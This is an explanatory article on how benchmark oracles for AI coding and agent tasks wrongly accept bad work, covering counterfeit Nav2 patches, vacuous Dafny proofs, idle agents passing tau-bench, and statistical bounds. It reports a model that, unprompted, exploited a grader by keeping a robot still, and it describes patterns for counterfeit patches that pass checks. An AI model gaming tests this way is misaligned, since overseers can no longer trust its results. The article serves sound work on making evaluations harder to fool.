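Measuring *a* and *r* once and applying them to every model assumes that all models make equally detectable mistakes and that the tests reject their correct work equally often. The strengthened tests from SWE-ABS changed the ranking of agents, which suggests that *a* differs between agents. A value of *a* measured on mutants may not match the value for any agent.

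The false rejection rate also differs between models, because some have seen the reference solutions in training. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of them, for the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was introduced around Django 4.1.

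Here is what that can do to a comparison between two models:

| | True share correct | *a* | *r* | Observed pass rate | Corrected with *a* = 0.10, *r* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Model Y, which remembers reference solutions | 45% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 49.6% | 56.6% |

Model Y is worse but ranks first. The correction makes the error larger because it raises Model Y's score to make up for rejections that Model Y mostly avoided. A shared correction cannot fix the order as long as *a* and *r* add up to less than 1, because a higher observed score then always becomes a higher corrected score.

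A safer method is to review random samples of each model's passing and failing submissions. Suppose a model passes half its tasks, and the review finds that 24% of its passing submissions are wrong and 4% of its failing ones are correct. Its true rate is then 0.50 × 0.76 + 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.40. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong submissions that pass, which here is (0.50 × 0.24) / 0.60 = 20%, not 24%. This method doesn't require *a* or *r* to be the same for every model, but it does require reviewers whose error rates are known from measurement.

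## Are there wrong programs that an oracle cannot reject at all?

Some wrong programs pass because their fault doesn't affect anything the oracle measures, as can happen when robot software is graded in a simulator. Others satisfy every stated requirement but violate an unstated one, which can happen even with a machine-checked proof. Repeating the same tests won't catch either kind.

### Grading a robot by its movements

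*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, presents 33 defects in Nav2, navigation software for robots. An AI model receives the faulty source files and a short description of the failure, and has to write a patch. Robot projects seldom have tests for such failures. In ROBUST, a collection of real robot bugs, only 15 of 156 runtime bugs came with a test that exercised them. Tuzikov therefore built an oracle around a physics simulator.

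The benchmark compiles each patch and sends a simulated robot on two missions. The fault mission triggers the defect, and the control mission uses the same code legitimately. The oracle checks measurements such as the distance to the goal, collisions, speed and whether the software is still running. As in SWE-bench, some criteria are fail-to-pass and others are pass-to-pass. Simulated runs of the same program can differ, so each mission runs three times and the patch has to pass every time.

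An early version of this oracle accepted a null submission, a patch that kept the robot still. For ten of the first 15 defects, the only criterion was that the robot avoid a collision, so a stationary robot always passed. Tuzikov predicted that a patch could exploit this and wrote one. The oracle scored it as a repair, although the robot had moved only about 10⁻¹⁸ metres. A model later used the same exploit unprompted. The control mission now has criteria that a stationary robot fails.

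### Eleven counterfeit patches

For a harder set of negative controls, Tuzikov wrote one counterfeit patch for each of the 11 defects in the benchmark at the time. Each one only hides the failure, much like the patches that deleted functionality in C programs. They follow five patterns:

| Pattern | What the patch does |
|---|---|
| Read-only parameter | accepts a new setting but keeps using the old one |
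| Blanket no-op callback | does nothing when a setting changes |
| Overfit to the fault value | handles only the value used in the fault mission |
| Over-broad rejection | refuses legal settings along with the bad one |
| Partial guard | protects against only part of the fault |

The positive controls were five correct fixes that differed from the reference solutions. The oracle accepted all 16 patches, and the counterfeits passed all 162 of their criterion checks. If Tuzikov had run only the correct fixes, the test would have shown no oracle errors.

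A counterfeit can also pass because of a mistake in the experiment. If the patch never reaches the robot's software, or the trigger never fires, its pass is no evidence about the oracle. Three earlier "discoveries" in the project had turned out to be errors in applying patches. For all 11 counterfeits, Tuzikov therefore confirmed four things:

1. The counterfeit's source code was in the version under test.
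2. The compiler had built the software after the patch was in place.
3. The fault trigger had reached the software.
4. The unpatched version failed.

The choice of wrong programs matters a great deal. On cases with independently assigned labels, the same oracle accepted two of eight wrong patches and rejected one of six correct ones.

### A second rule for the same runs

The original rule checks whether each run falls within a range based on the reference solution's runs. Suppose the reference robot takes between 40 and 60 seconds to reach its goal, and a counterfeit takes 58, 59 and 59 seconds in three runs. Each run is within the range, so the counterfeit passes, although three runs so close to the upper limit are suspicious.

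Tuzikov tried a second rule that compares the runs as groups. For each measurement, a Mann–Whitney U test ranks the candidate's and the reference's runs together and calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a difference in ranks at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. The rule rejects the patch if any *p*-value, after correction for the number of measurements, is below the significance level α.

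| Rule | Counterfeits rejected | Correct fixes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranges | 0 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Group comparison, α = 0.001 | 1 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Group comparison, α = 0.01 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Group comparison, α = 0.05 | 7 of 11 | 1 of 5 |

The improvement required no new simulations. At α = 0.01, the rule caught four counterfeits and rejected none of the five correct fixes, which Tuzikov calls a free lunch on this data. But five is a small sample, and a rule that wrongly rejected 45% of correct fixes would still have a 5% chance of accepting all five. The published scores for AI models still use the original rule.

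### The observability bound

Four counterfeits survived every version of the second rule. Tuzikov explains such cases with a limit called the observability bound. Let σ be everything that happens inside the software during a run, and let π(σ) be the record available to the oracle, such as the robot's position and speed. A rule *D* turns that record into a verdict. If a counterfeit and the reference solution leave the same record, then

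$$\pi(\sigma_{\text{counterfeit}})=\pi(\sigma_{\text{reference}})\;\Rightarrow\; D(\pi(\sigma_{\text{counterfeit}}))=D(\pi(\sigma_{\text{reference}})).$$

Any rule that rejects the counterfeit must therefore reject the reference solution too, however strict the rule is. Replacing pass or fail with a score doesn't help. When runs vary at random, if the two programs have the same probability of producing each possible record, any rule is equally likely to accept either program, and more runs won't separate them.

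One of the defects shows how this can happen. It is in AMCL, the part of Nav2 that estimates where the robot is. AMCL keeps many guesses about the robot's position and regularly resamples them, dropping poor guesses and copying good ones. A setting controls how many updates pass between resamplings. In simplified form:

```c
if (updates % interval == 0) resample();
```

The `%` operator divides and returns the remainder, so an interval of 0 makes the program divide by zero. AMCL guards against this at startup, but not when somebody changes the setting later. The reference solution replaces an illegal 0 with a legal value. The counterfeit prints a warning, reports success and stores the new value in a variable that no other code reads, so the interval in use never changes.

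| Version | Fault mission sets the interval to 0 | Control mission sets the interval to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | divides by zero | resamples at every fourth update |
| Reference solution | resamples at every update | resamples at every fourth update |
| Counterfeit | resamples at every update | resamples at every update |

On the fault mission, the reference solution and the counterfeit do exactly the same thing. On the control mission, they differ internally, but the robot moves the same way, and the oracle measures its movement.

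Counting the resamplings would expose this counterfeit. Querying the software for its current setting might not, because a counterfeit could return the 4 from its unused variable. Log messages are also unreliable. Comparing them seemed to flag six of the 11 counterfeits, but mostly because Tuzikov had worded the warnings differently. A counterfeit can copy the reference solution's wording. Only the two that rejected a legal setting could be identified from the control mission's logs.

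### What the survivors show

A counterfeit may survive these rules even though its record differs from the reference solution's, because the difference may be too small to detect in a few runs. Suppose the second rule compares three runs of a counterfeit with 26 of the reference, about the average number stored per defect. There are 3,654 ways to choose which three of the 29 ranks belong to the counterfeit. If its three values are all higher than every reference value, an exact two-sided test gives *p* = 2/3,654, or about 0.0005.

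With ten measurements and α = 0.01, the correction requires the smallest *p*-value to be at most 0.001. If one reference value exceeded the lowest of the counterfeit's three, *p* would rise to 0.0011 and that measurement would no longer suffice for rejection. More runs might therefore expose some of the survivors. Showing that the records are truly the same requires an argument from the code, as in the AMCL example.

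Tuzikov also writes that no additional mission can recover a difference missing from the record. That is true only if the records match on every possible mission. For example, if a mission set the interval to 1,000, the reference solution might lose track of the robot and take a different route, while the counterfeit behaved as before.

The 11 counterfeits prove that the original oracle accepts such patches, but not how common they are, because one person who knew the defects and the criteria wrote them all. According to the oracle, the study's three AI models, which were not given the pass thresholds, repaired between 24.2% and 36.4% of the 33 defects. Some of those repairs may be counterfeit, but the oracle may also have rejected some real ones, because a correct patch with a 90% chance of passing each run has only a 73% chance of passing three runs (0.9³).

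### Do unit tests have the same gap?

Benchmarks based on unit tests can have a similar gap, because a test that can check the program's state doesn't always do so. Tuzikov claims that they have no comparable gap, because their tests can check the state almost directly. But Suite C in the sorting example checked only the returned list, so no stricter comparison of returned lists could have caught the program that altered the caller's list. The browser tests of the data table likewise passed with the library's resizing code disconnected, because the demo page looked the same.

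These gaps are usually easier to close than the one in the robot simulator. A tester can copy the caller's list before running the program and compare the two afterwards. Many other missed bugs can be caught just by testing a different input. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) describes a bug in code from the algebra library SymPy that was supposed to list the rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place. The code compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original. Given [1, 0], it accepted the same list, [1, 0], as a valid rearrangement because both positions differ from [0, 1]. The project's tests missed the bug, but a test with that input would catch it.

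Another of their examples is closer to the robot problem. A database log adds a record and then updates an index. If the power fails between the two steps, the index is wrong. When a test lets the program finish, the files can look exactly like those from a safe version, so comparing them more carefully won't help. The tester has to interrupt the program between the steps. Unit tests can therefore have the same kind of gap, although testers can often close it with one more line of code.

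### A verified sort that returns nothing

A proof checker avoids one weakness of testing, because a proof covers every permitted input, including those nobody has tried. Amrollahi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing a bug that affects one in 10,000 inputs.

But a proof covers only the properties in the specification. Let *P* be the precondition, which says which inputs are allowed, and *Q* the postcondition, which says what the output must satisfy. The checker accepts a program *M* if it can establish that

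$$\text{for every input } x,\quad P(x)\Rightarrow Q(x,M(x)).$$

If a wrong program satisfies this formula, adding inputs can't expose it, because the formula already covers them all.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its keyword `ensures` introduces a postcondition. This specification for sorting whole numbers demands only that the output be in order:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
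  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no item be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no pair of items to be out of order, so the postcondition holds for every input and Dafny verifies the program, even though it never sorts anything.

Teachers use this mistake as an exercise. Appel (2013) has students replace a sorting routine with one that fills the array with zeros, then prove that it meets the same kind of specification. The missing requirement is that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times:

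```dafny
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats. With this line added, the program that returns an empty list fails on any non-empty input. Of the eight wrong sorting programs listed earlier, the ordering requirement alone also accepts the one that drops records with repeated keys, the one that repeats the smallest record, and the one that returns a fixed list, if that list is in order. The added line rejects all of these.

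That line is also harder to prove. In *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015), student groups verified two sorting algorithms with a different tool. Every group whose specification didn't contradict itself could prove that the output was sorted, but many struggled to prove that it contained the original items.

Weak specifications also occur in real projects. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes an attack on IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Researchers disabled the code that removed duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

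### Do accepted proofs constrain the program?

In the preprint *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often accepted programs had any postcondition. They reproduced an existing system in which a language model writes Dafny code and the Dafny compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three sets of programming tasks.

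They then checked whether the accepted programs had postconditions, and whether any of those used a property or function defined in a separate specification file. This check only compares names, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
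| Accepted programs whose postcondition used a definition from the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. A tutorial from Dafny (2023) explains that even without an explicit specification, the verifier must prove that a program never reads outside an array and that it finishes, but neither proof shows that the program's answer is right.

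The 1.9% figure is uncertain because the name check can be wrong in both directions. It rejects `ensures result == 2 * x`, which fully determines the answer but uses no name from the specification file, and it accepts a named property defined as always true. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that failing the check doesn't prove a specification is empty.

Most of the programs were correct. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all the programs passed the ordinary tests, and 77.4% passed a stricter set. The example in the model's prompt had no postcondition and put the expected answers in statements that Dafny checks only when the program runs. The model probably copied that style, so the results apply to this system and prompt, not to Dafny programs in general.

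Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program failing the name check. On one set of Rust tasks, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another set. An incomplete specification could explain these failures, but so could an error in translating Dafny to Rust or a faulty test.

A more direct check, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into code and runs it on right and wrong answers. Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. For the list [5, 3, 7], the postcondition accepts the right answer, 7, but also accepts 0, a wrong answer that serves as a negative control for the specification. Of 1,316 programs that had passed both Dafny and the hidden tests, 535 (40.7%) also passed a set of checks that included Post2Exe.

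### Finding out what a specification leaves open

Mutation testing also works on specifications. The tester changes the program but not the specification, then checks whether the verifier still accepts the program. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) describe a program that finds the items two arrays have in common. Its postcondition requires every returned item to be in both arrays, but doesn't require the program to return every such item. Deleting one `if` block makes the program always return an empty list, and it still verifies. They examined 284 surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications in real Dafny programs.

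Silva and colleagues look for two programs that satisfy the same specification and a valid input on which their outputs differ. One task was to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is too large. The specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 passed verification. The original program returned 462 for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum gap of 1.

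They showed in this way that 3,323 of 3,910 specifications allowed more than one output. This proportion is not an error rate, because the larger of their two sources deliberately includes weak specifications and because allowing several outputs can be right. For example, the earlier sorting task left open the order of records with equal keys, so a correct specification for it would count as weak here. The count also misses specifications that allow only one output when that output is wrong.

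A proof can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other, so that anything follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a negative control for this, in which a tool replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and checks the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and contradictory assumptions are the likely cause. Researchers who verify hardware and software models call such empty successes vacuity, a term that *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces to work published in 2001. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) found only two vacuous properties among the 207 it checked in industrial control programs, one of them because a pump in the program never ran.

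### Observing more or specifying more

When a wrong program passes, a developer can start by comparing its record with the reference solution's. If the records differ, a better rule may be enough to reject the program, as it was for some of the robot patches. If they match, the oracle needs more data, from either a new mission or new measurements. Tuzikov recommends recording the navigation software's internal planning and the sequence of commands it sends to the robot.

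With a proof checker, the developer has to add a postcondition that the wrong program violates and the reference solution meets. For the SymPy bug, Amrollahi and colleagues specified that any rearrangement the program accepts must move every item, which rules out the faulty code. They point out that a program that accepts no rearrangements also satisfies this specification. To rule out that program, the specification must also require the program to accept every rearrangement that moves every item.

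Adding a measurement or postcondition can make the oracle too strict, so each addition needs its own positive controls. For example, a test that counts resamplings would reject a correct repair that estimates the robot's position by another method.

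## How can a control give a false result?

A script usually runs the controls and counts the rejections, and a fault in the script can look like a perfect result. Hill had 16 tampered evidence bundles that his verifier was supposed to refuse. One run reported that it had refused all of them, but the verifier had never started. Every attempt had ended with exit code 127, which usually means the computer couldn't find the command, and the script counted any code other than 0 as a refusal. Months later, a wrong path caused the same mistake with exit code 2. This time an untampered bundle failed too, which revealed the problem.

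### Rejected for the wrong reason

An oracle may reject a wrong program for a reason unrelated to its fault. The program may not compile, it may run out of time, or it may never have reached the test machine, which is why Tuzikov confirmed that each counterfeit patch was in the robot software under test. (A control that isn't actually wrong, such as an equivalent mutant, misleads in the opposite direction, by making the oracle look too lax.)

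If the test server in suite 3 for the currency service fails to start, the suite rejects every program, and the rejection of the correct version reveals the problem.

Now suppose the server works, but version 4, which hides errors from the ledger, contains a typing mistake and can't run. The suite accepts the correct version and rejects all five wrong ones, exactly as it should. But nobody has found out whether it notices a hidden ledger error. If a developer later deleted that check, the results would stay the same. Comparing reasons exposes the mistake:

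| Wrong version | Expected reason | Actual reason | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conversion deleted | wrong amount in the ledger | wrong amount in the ledger | yes |
| 4. Errors swallowed | no error after a refused invoice | syntax error | **no** |
| 5. Only euros handled | wrong amount for pounds and francs | wrong amount for pounds and francs | yes |

The remedy is therefore to store the expected reason with each control, and to count a rejection only if the reason matches.

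Many graders don't record enough information to distinguish a crash from a wrong answer. One grader in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) recorded only whether an answer was correct, how long it took and whether it timed out, so it counted crashes as wrong answers. A rerun of 300 of these "wrong answers" found 170 crashes, 128 real wrong answers and 2 borderline slow runs.

Programming contests use more detailed labels. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) lists the usual ones: compile error, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, runtime error and wrong answer. But the judge reports only the first failure, so a timeout on one test can hide a wrong answer on the next. The label can also be misleading. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that many submissions labelled as timeouts were running out of memory but hit the time limit first.

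Researchers who plant bugs have to decide what counts as catching one. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) tests programs that language models translated from C to Rust. A planted bug counts as caught only if the harness finds a wrong output or a crash on an input for which the original program's behaviour is defined. Hangs don't count, nor do differences only in error messages.

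Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, set a stricter rule. Their tool forces one yes-or-no decision in a Java program to go a particular way, then reruns the tests that reach it. A test gets credit for checking an outcome only if four things are true:

1. The test reaches the decision.
2. Forcing the decision changes the path the program takes there.
3. The test passes on the original program and fails on the altered one.
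4. The first difference between the two runs at that decision shows which outcome changed.

Timeouts and memory failures don't count as detections. Crashes do, but the tool records them separately from failed assertions.

The second condition also helps explain why a mutant survives. In eleven Java projects, 53% of the surviving mutants never changed the path any test took through the altered decision, so catching them takes a new input. For the other 47%, the path changed but the tests still passed, so a stronger assertion might be enough.

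### Matching the whole list of reasons

An oracle often reports several reasons for a rejection, so finding the expected one among them is weak evidence. Hill saw why when he ran his tampered bundles, by then 20, on a copy of the project downloaded with Git for Windows' default settings, which change the line endings of text files. The files therefore no longer matched their recorded hashes. The verifier still refused all 20 bundles with the usual exit code, but for 14 of them the intended reason had disappeared, leaving the hash mismatches. For another bundle, the intended reason was still there, but as one of 14 reasons.

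His earlier tests for individual refusals are stricter because each requires the exact list of reasons. For most of them, he also disabled the check being tested and confirmed that the tampered bundle then passed, which shows that no other check caused the refusal. This exposed several tests that had relied on an outdated hash, and he rewrote them.

Exact lists need more upkeep because any rewording of a message breaks the match. Short, stable codes such as `wrong-amount` avoid most of that work.

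### When the software changes

A control can stop working without anyone editing it. One of Hill's automated jobs downloaded three extra repositories so that six more tests could run. A folder path was wrong, so the tests couldn't find the repositories and skipped themselves, but the job still reported a perfect score.

The label on a control can also go out of date. If the company with the currency service decides to keep its ledger in each customer's own currency, version 1, which posts the amount without converting it, becomes correct. Hill had the reverse problem when two real bundles that his tests expected the verifier to accept began to fail, although the verifier hadn't changed. The failures came from new editions of the bundles, one of which the verifier correctly rejected because it listed evidence that no check read.

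A checker can also end up giving the same answer whatever it examines. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes how to recognise such a checker. It studies tools that audit servers' encryption settings, including post-quantum key exchange, which is meant to keep recorded traffic unreadable to future quantum computers. Han built seven configurations that removed this protection for an ordinary client. None of them changed any of five summary results that an automated pipeline could use, such as a grade or an exit code.

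The summaries either don't account for this kind of loss or never change at all. To find out which, Han added a server with an unrelated weakness that the tool ought to report, which the paper calls a discrimination control. A weak encryption key lowered one tool's grade from A+ to B, so that grade can respond to a weakness but gives no weight to the post-quantum setting. Three of the five results didn't change for anything in the comparison, so their staying the same across the seven configurations can't be used to judge those configurations.

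One of those three was a policy check that failed every server, including the properly protected one, because of other settings such as cipher order. Anyone who tried it only on an unprotected server would have concluded that it had caught the fault.

### Planting defects in an oracle

A direct way to test a set of controls is to break the oracle on purpose and see whether any control gives an unexpected result. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, did this with the oracle of tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which an idle agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. To determine the expected final state, this oracle resets the database, runs the reference solution's actions and hashes the result, so it writes to the same database it is grading.

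Chen wrote eight checks. Five are about the state of the database:

- Scoring must not change the database.
- Scoring the same episode twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which episodes are scored must not matter.
- If the oracle hits an error halfway, it must restore the database and report the error.
- After a session ends, the database must still hold what the agent left there.

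Some controls have known answers. An agent must fail if it does nothing, or if it says the right words without making the required changes. The reference solution must pass, as must an accepted alternative spelling of a required reply.

Chen then wrote 21 faulty variants of the oracle, covering seven kinds of defect, and planted each in tau-bench's shop tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial set of tasks, making 63 combinations. In six, Chen's probes found no difference in behaviour from the working oracle, so Chen left them out of the main count, much as Du and colleagues set aside mutants without a witness.

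| Defect planted in the oracle | Combinations | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Never restores the database | 9 | 9 |
| Restores it only if scoring succeeds | 9 | 9 |
| Doesn't restore the list of recorded actions | 9 | 9 |
| Verdict depends on the order of scoring | 9 | 9 |
| Always passes | 9 | 6 |
| Ignores the database | 7 | 7 |
| Rejects alternative spellings | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **57** | **54** |

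The same variant, an oracle that hides its own errors, was missed in all three targets. The check on error handling applies only when the oracle raises an error, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. A script that runs controls should therefore treat "not applicable" as an unexpected result unless someone has approved it in advance.

Four of the eight checks were redundant, since removing any one of them would not have let another defect through. The check with the two agents that do no real work was the most useful and the only one to detect 15 of the planted defects. Chen wrote both the checks and the defects, so detecting 54 of the 57 planted defects doesn't predict how many unknown defects the checks would find.

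### The fault in the unmodified oracle

Chen found in an earlier study that tau-bench's own oracle already had one of these defects. It never restored the database after replaying the reference solution. On a reproduction of the original code, the new check of the database's final state failed for every task sampled. The repaired oracle passed all eight new checks.

The oracle's first verdict is correct, and tau-bench's own software uses it, so tau-bench's scores were unaffected. But Chen's harness scored each episode again after the session had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution's changes, so almost every agent passed the database check, including one that changed nothing and said goodbye.

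Chen replayed each agent's recorded actions from the 4,320 episodes on a clean database, because the models would have behaved differently in a rerun. The number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points. The agent with the highest original score dropped to third, although its original lead had been too small to be meaningful.

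An idle agent would have revealed this fault if Chen's harness had scored it, but not if tau-bench's own software had. Controls therefore need to go through exactly the same steps as real submissions.

Chen also tried the checks on a second benchmark but could not complete them. Software outside that benchmark could not reconstruct the final state of a correct solution, so there was no positive control.

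### Disabling each refusal in a verifier

Hill planted a simpler defect in his verifier by removing its refusals one at a time. The verifier checks evidence bundles, which are folders of result files with a manifest. The manifest gives a hash for each file, the headline numbers, and a list of the checks that should recompute those numbers from the files. If the verifier accepts a bundle, its numbers go into a public registry. A matching hash shows that a file is the one the manifest describes, but whoever writes the manifest can record the hash of a false or empty file.

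After fixing the flaw that the outside engineer had found, Hill found four more ways to get false numbers accepted. Each forged bundle had correct hashes but was arranged so that a check was missing, was skipped or had nothing left to reject.

His script could remove 75 of the 112 refusals, one at a time, without causing any failures. Three of the four forgeries got past refusals among these 75. The fourth succeeded because nobody had written the refusal needed to stop it, and deleting existing refusals can't reveal a missing one.

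The unit tests made all 37 detections. Used alone, the 16 tampered bundles would have detected 10 deletions, and they could not have detected more than 16 because each bundle can expose at most one. Deleting a check lets a bundle through only if no other check refuses it, so a bundle refused by two checks exposes neither deletion. A corpus with one bundle per imagined attack can therefore test a smaller share of the checks as the verifier grows.

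After Hill fixed the four flaws, the script wrongly reported that the tests had detected all 119 deletions, when the true figure was 39. Two tests had been failing before the script deleted anything, so every run ended in a failure and the script counted every deletion as detected. The script now starts only if all the tests pass.

The script also checks how many refusals it finds, because merging refusals can raise the score while less of the verifier is tested. Hill showed this by moving four refusals into one shared function, which didn't change what the verifier did. The script then counted 140 refusals instead of 143. Deleting the shared line disabled all four at once, so a test for any one of them was enough to detect the deletion.

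By August 2026, tests detected all 143 deletions, not counting three refusals that Hill considered unreachable. The score had reached 100% once before, at 131 of 131, then fell to 139 of 143 when he added a feature with 12 new refusals. It fell because some of the new refusals had no test yet, not because any test had stopped working.

### A harness that passed its own checks

Checks written for a harness can share its author's blind spots. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, describes a harness for measuring whether AI agents help banks check their credit models. It uses invented data and has not yet evaluated an agent. Three earlier versions passed every one of their own checks:

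| Version | Checks passed | Defects found later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 of 15 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 41 of 41 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 62 of 62 | 1 |

The author's AI-assisted reviews found the nine defects. In version 0.4, the part that compared a candidate program with the reference never ran the candidate, so every comparison passed. That version also silently repaired a tampered case file. In version 0.3, two implementations that were supposed to check each other shared code, so an error in that code would have appeared in both.

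The defect in version 0.6 was that the harness left out unusable answers when it calculated the miss rate. If an agent had to find two faults, found one and returned an unusable answer for the other, the miss rate was 0 out of 1 instead of 1 out of 2.

Ahmadi Achachlouei now keeps 16 mutants of the harness that recreate these defects, and each one fails a named check among the current 64. Three of the mutants passed until the author added checks aimed at them, so the result shows that the checks would catch the old defects if they returned, but gives little evidence about new ones. One of the old defects was wording that hinted at the right answer. The checks now search for such wording, but three rephrased hints still pass all 64.

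### A procedure for each release

Some benchmark developers already run controls before release. *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of changes to websites, has a reference solution and a plausible wrong solution for each of 479 tasks. Before any model attempted a task, the reference had to pass every check and the wrong solution had to fail at least one, and all 479 pairs did so. In one wrong solution, an online shop kept its products and prices but lost the styling that the task was about. But a wrong solution needs to fail only one check, so a broken check could go unnoticed, as in Veit's security task.

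A fuller procedure for each release of an evaluation would be:

1. Install the release in a clean environment and run the positive controls. Stop if one fails, because rejections mean little while the oracle also rejects correct programs.
2. Run the null submissions through the same steps as real submissions. If the oracle can change what it grades, score one of them twice and compare the verdicts.
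3. Run the known-bad corpus, and compare each verdict and its full list of reasons with the stored ones.
4. Compare the number of controls that ran with the number expected, so that skipped ones don't go unnoticed.
5. Disable each of the oracle's rejections in turn in a copy, and confirm that at least one control gives an unexpected result. For the 143 refusals in Hill's verifier, this took under six minutes.
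6. Block the release if any verdict or reason is unexpected. If the change was intended, someone has to approve it and update the stored result.
7. Add every newly found false acceptance to the corpus, with its witness and the expected reason. Confirm that the old release accepts the program and the new one rejects it.

For example, if somebody confirms that suite 3 accepts the currency service that posts every invoice twice, that program goes into the corpus with the expected reason for rejection, "two records for one invoice". A suitable positive control for the new check would be a correct version that retries after the ledger refuses a record, because a check that counted attempts instead of records would wrongly reject it.

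## What does rejecting every known-bad program show?

An oracle that rejects every program in a known-bad corpus may still accept a wrong program whose fault does not appear in the corpus. Accepting even one wrong program, however, proves that the oracle has a gap. Suite 3 for the currency service would have a gap if it accepted a program that posts every invoice twice, even if it had rejected 300 other wrong programs.

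Medical researchers have the same difficulty when nobody in a drug trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For an oracle, the corresponding questions are how hard the wrong programs were to reject and how many there were, and the second is easier to deal with.

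### The bound when nothing gets through

Let *a* be the oracle's false acceptance rate for some population of wrong programs. If a tester draws *n* of those programs independently and at random, the chance that the oracle rejects them all is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With *a* at 24%, an oracle would reject 11 in a row only about 5% of the time. Eleven rejections are therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 24%. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *a* gives the 95% upper bound:

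$$a_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derived this formula for small drug trials and warned against calling a treatment harmless just because it caused no side effects in a few patients. The table also shows the bound when the oracle accepts exactly one program.

| Wrong programs tested | Upper bound if none passes | Upper bound if one passes |
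|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 11 | 24% | 36% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 7.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

For more than about 30 programs, 3/*n* is a good approximation to the first bound. The 95% means that if many testers used this method, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true rate.

The bound applies only to the population the tester sampled, and few known-bad corpora are random samples. Tuzikov wrote all 11 counterfeit robot patches himself, so even if a better oracle rejected all 11, the 24% bound would not apply to patches AI models write.

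Selection can also make a perfect result inevitable. ProductWebBench's checks rejected all 479 of its wrong solutions, a result for which the formula gives a bound of 0.6%. But a task was released only if its checks rejected its wrong solution.

### Ten variants of one fault

The formula also assumes that the programs are independent. Suppose a corpus for the sorting task has 300 wrong programs, made by writing 30 variants of each of ten faults. Thirty of them lose records with repeated keys and differ only in variable names and layout. A suite will reject or accept all 30 depending on whether it tests a repeated key, so the other 29 verdicts add no information to the first.

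If variants of the same fault always get the same verdict, the corpus provides ten observations. Rejecting all 300 programs then gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of such faults that the suite misses, instead of 1%. If variants sometimes get different verdicts, the effective number of observations is between 10 and 300. The results can't show where in that range it falls, because every verdict was the same.

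### A family that always escapes

Consider a constructed suite for the currency service that checks the posted amounts thoroughly but never makes the ledger refuse an invoice. Its corpus has two families of fault:

| Family | Wrong programs | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts a wrong amount | 190 | 190 | 100% |
| Hides an error from the ledger | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **200** | **190** | **95%** |

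The total of 95% looks respectable, although the suite never catches a hidden error. It also depends on how many programs of each kind the developer happened to write. If *w<sub>f</sub>* is family *f*'s share of the wrong programs and *a<sub>f</sub>* is the false acceptance rate within that family, the overall rate is

$$a=\sum_f w_f\,a_f.$$

This suite's false acceptance rate is 5% if 5% of a model's wrong submissions contain hidden ledger errors, and 40% if 40% do.

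Random sampling doesn't reliably reveal the problem. If 3% of wrong submissions have hidden ledger errors, a random sample of 30 wrong submissions has a 40% chance of containing none of them. The suite would then reject all 30, and the tester would report an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of wrong submissions it accepts. That bound would be correct, since the actual share is 3%, but it wouldn't show that the suite accepts every submission with a hidden ledger error.

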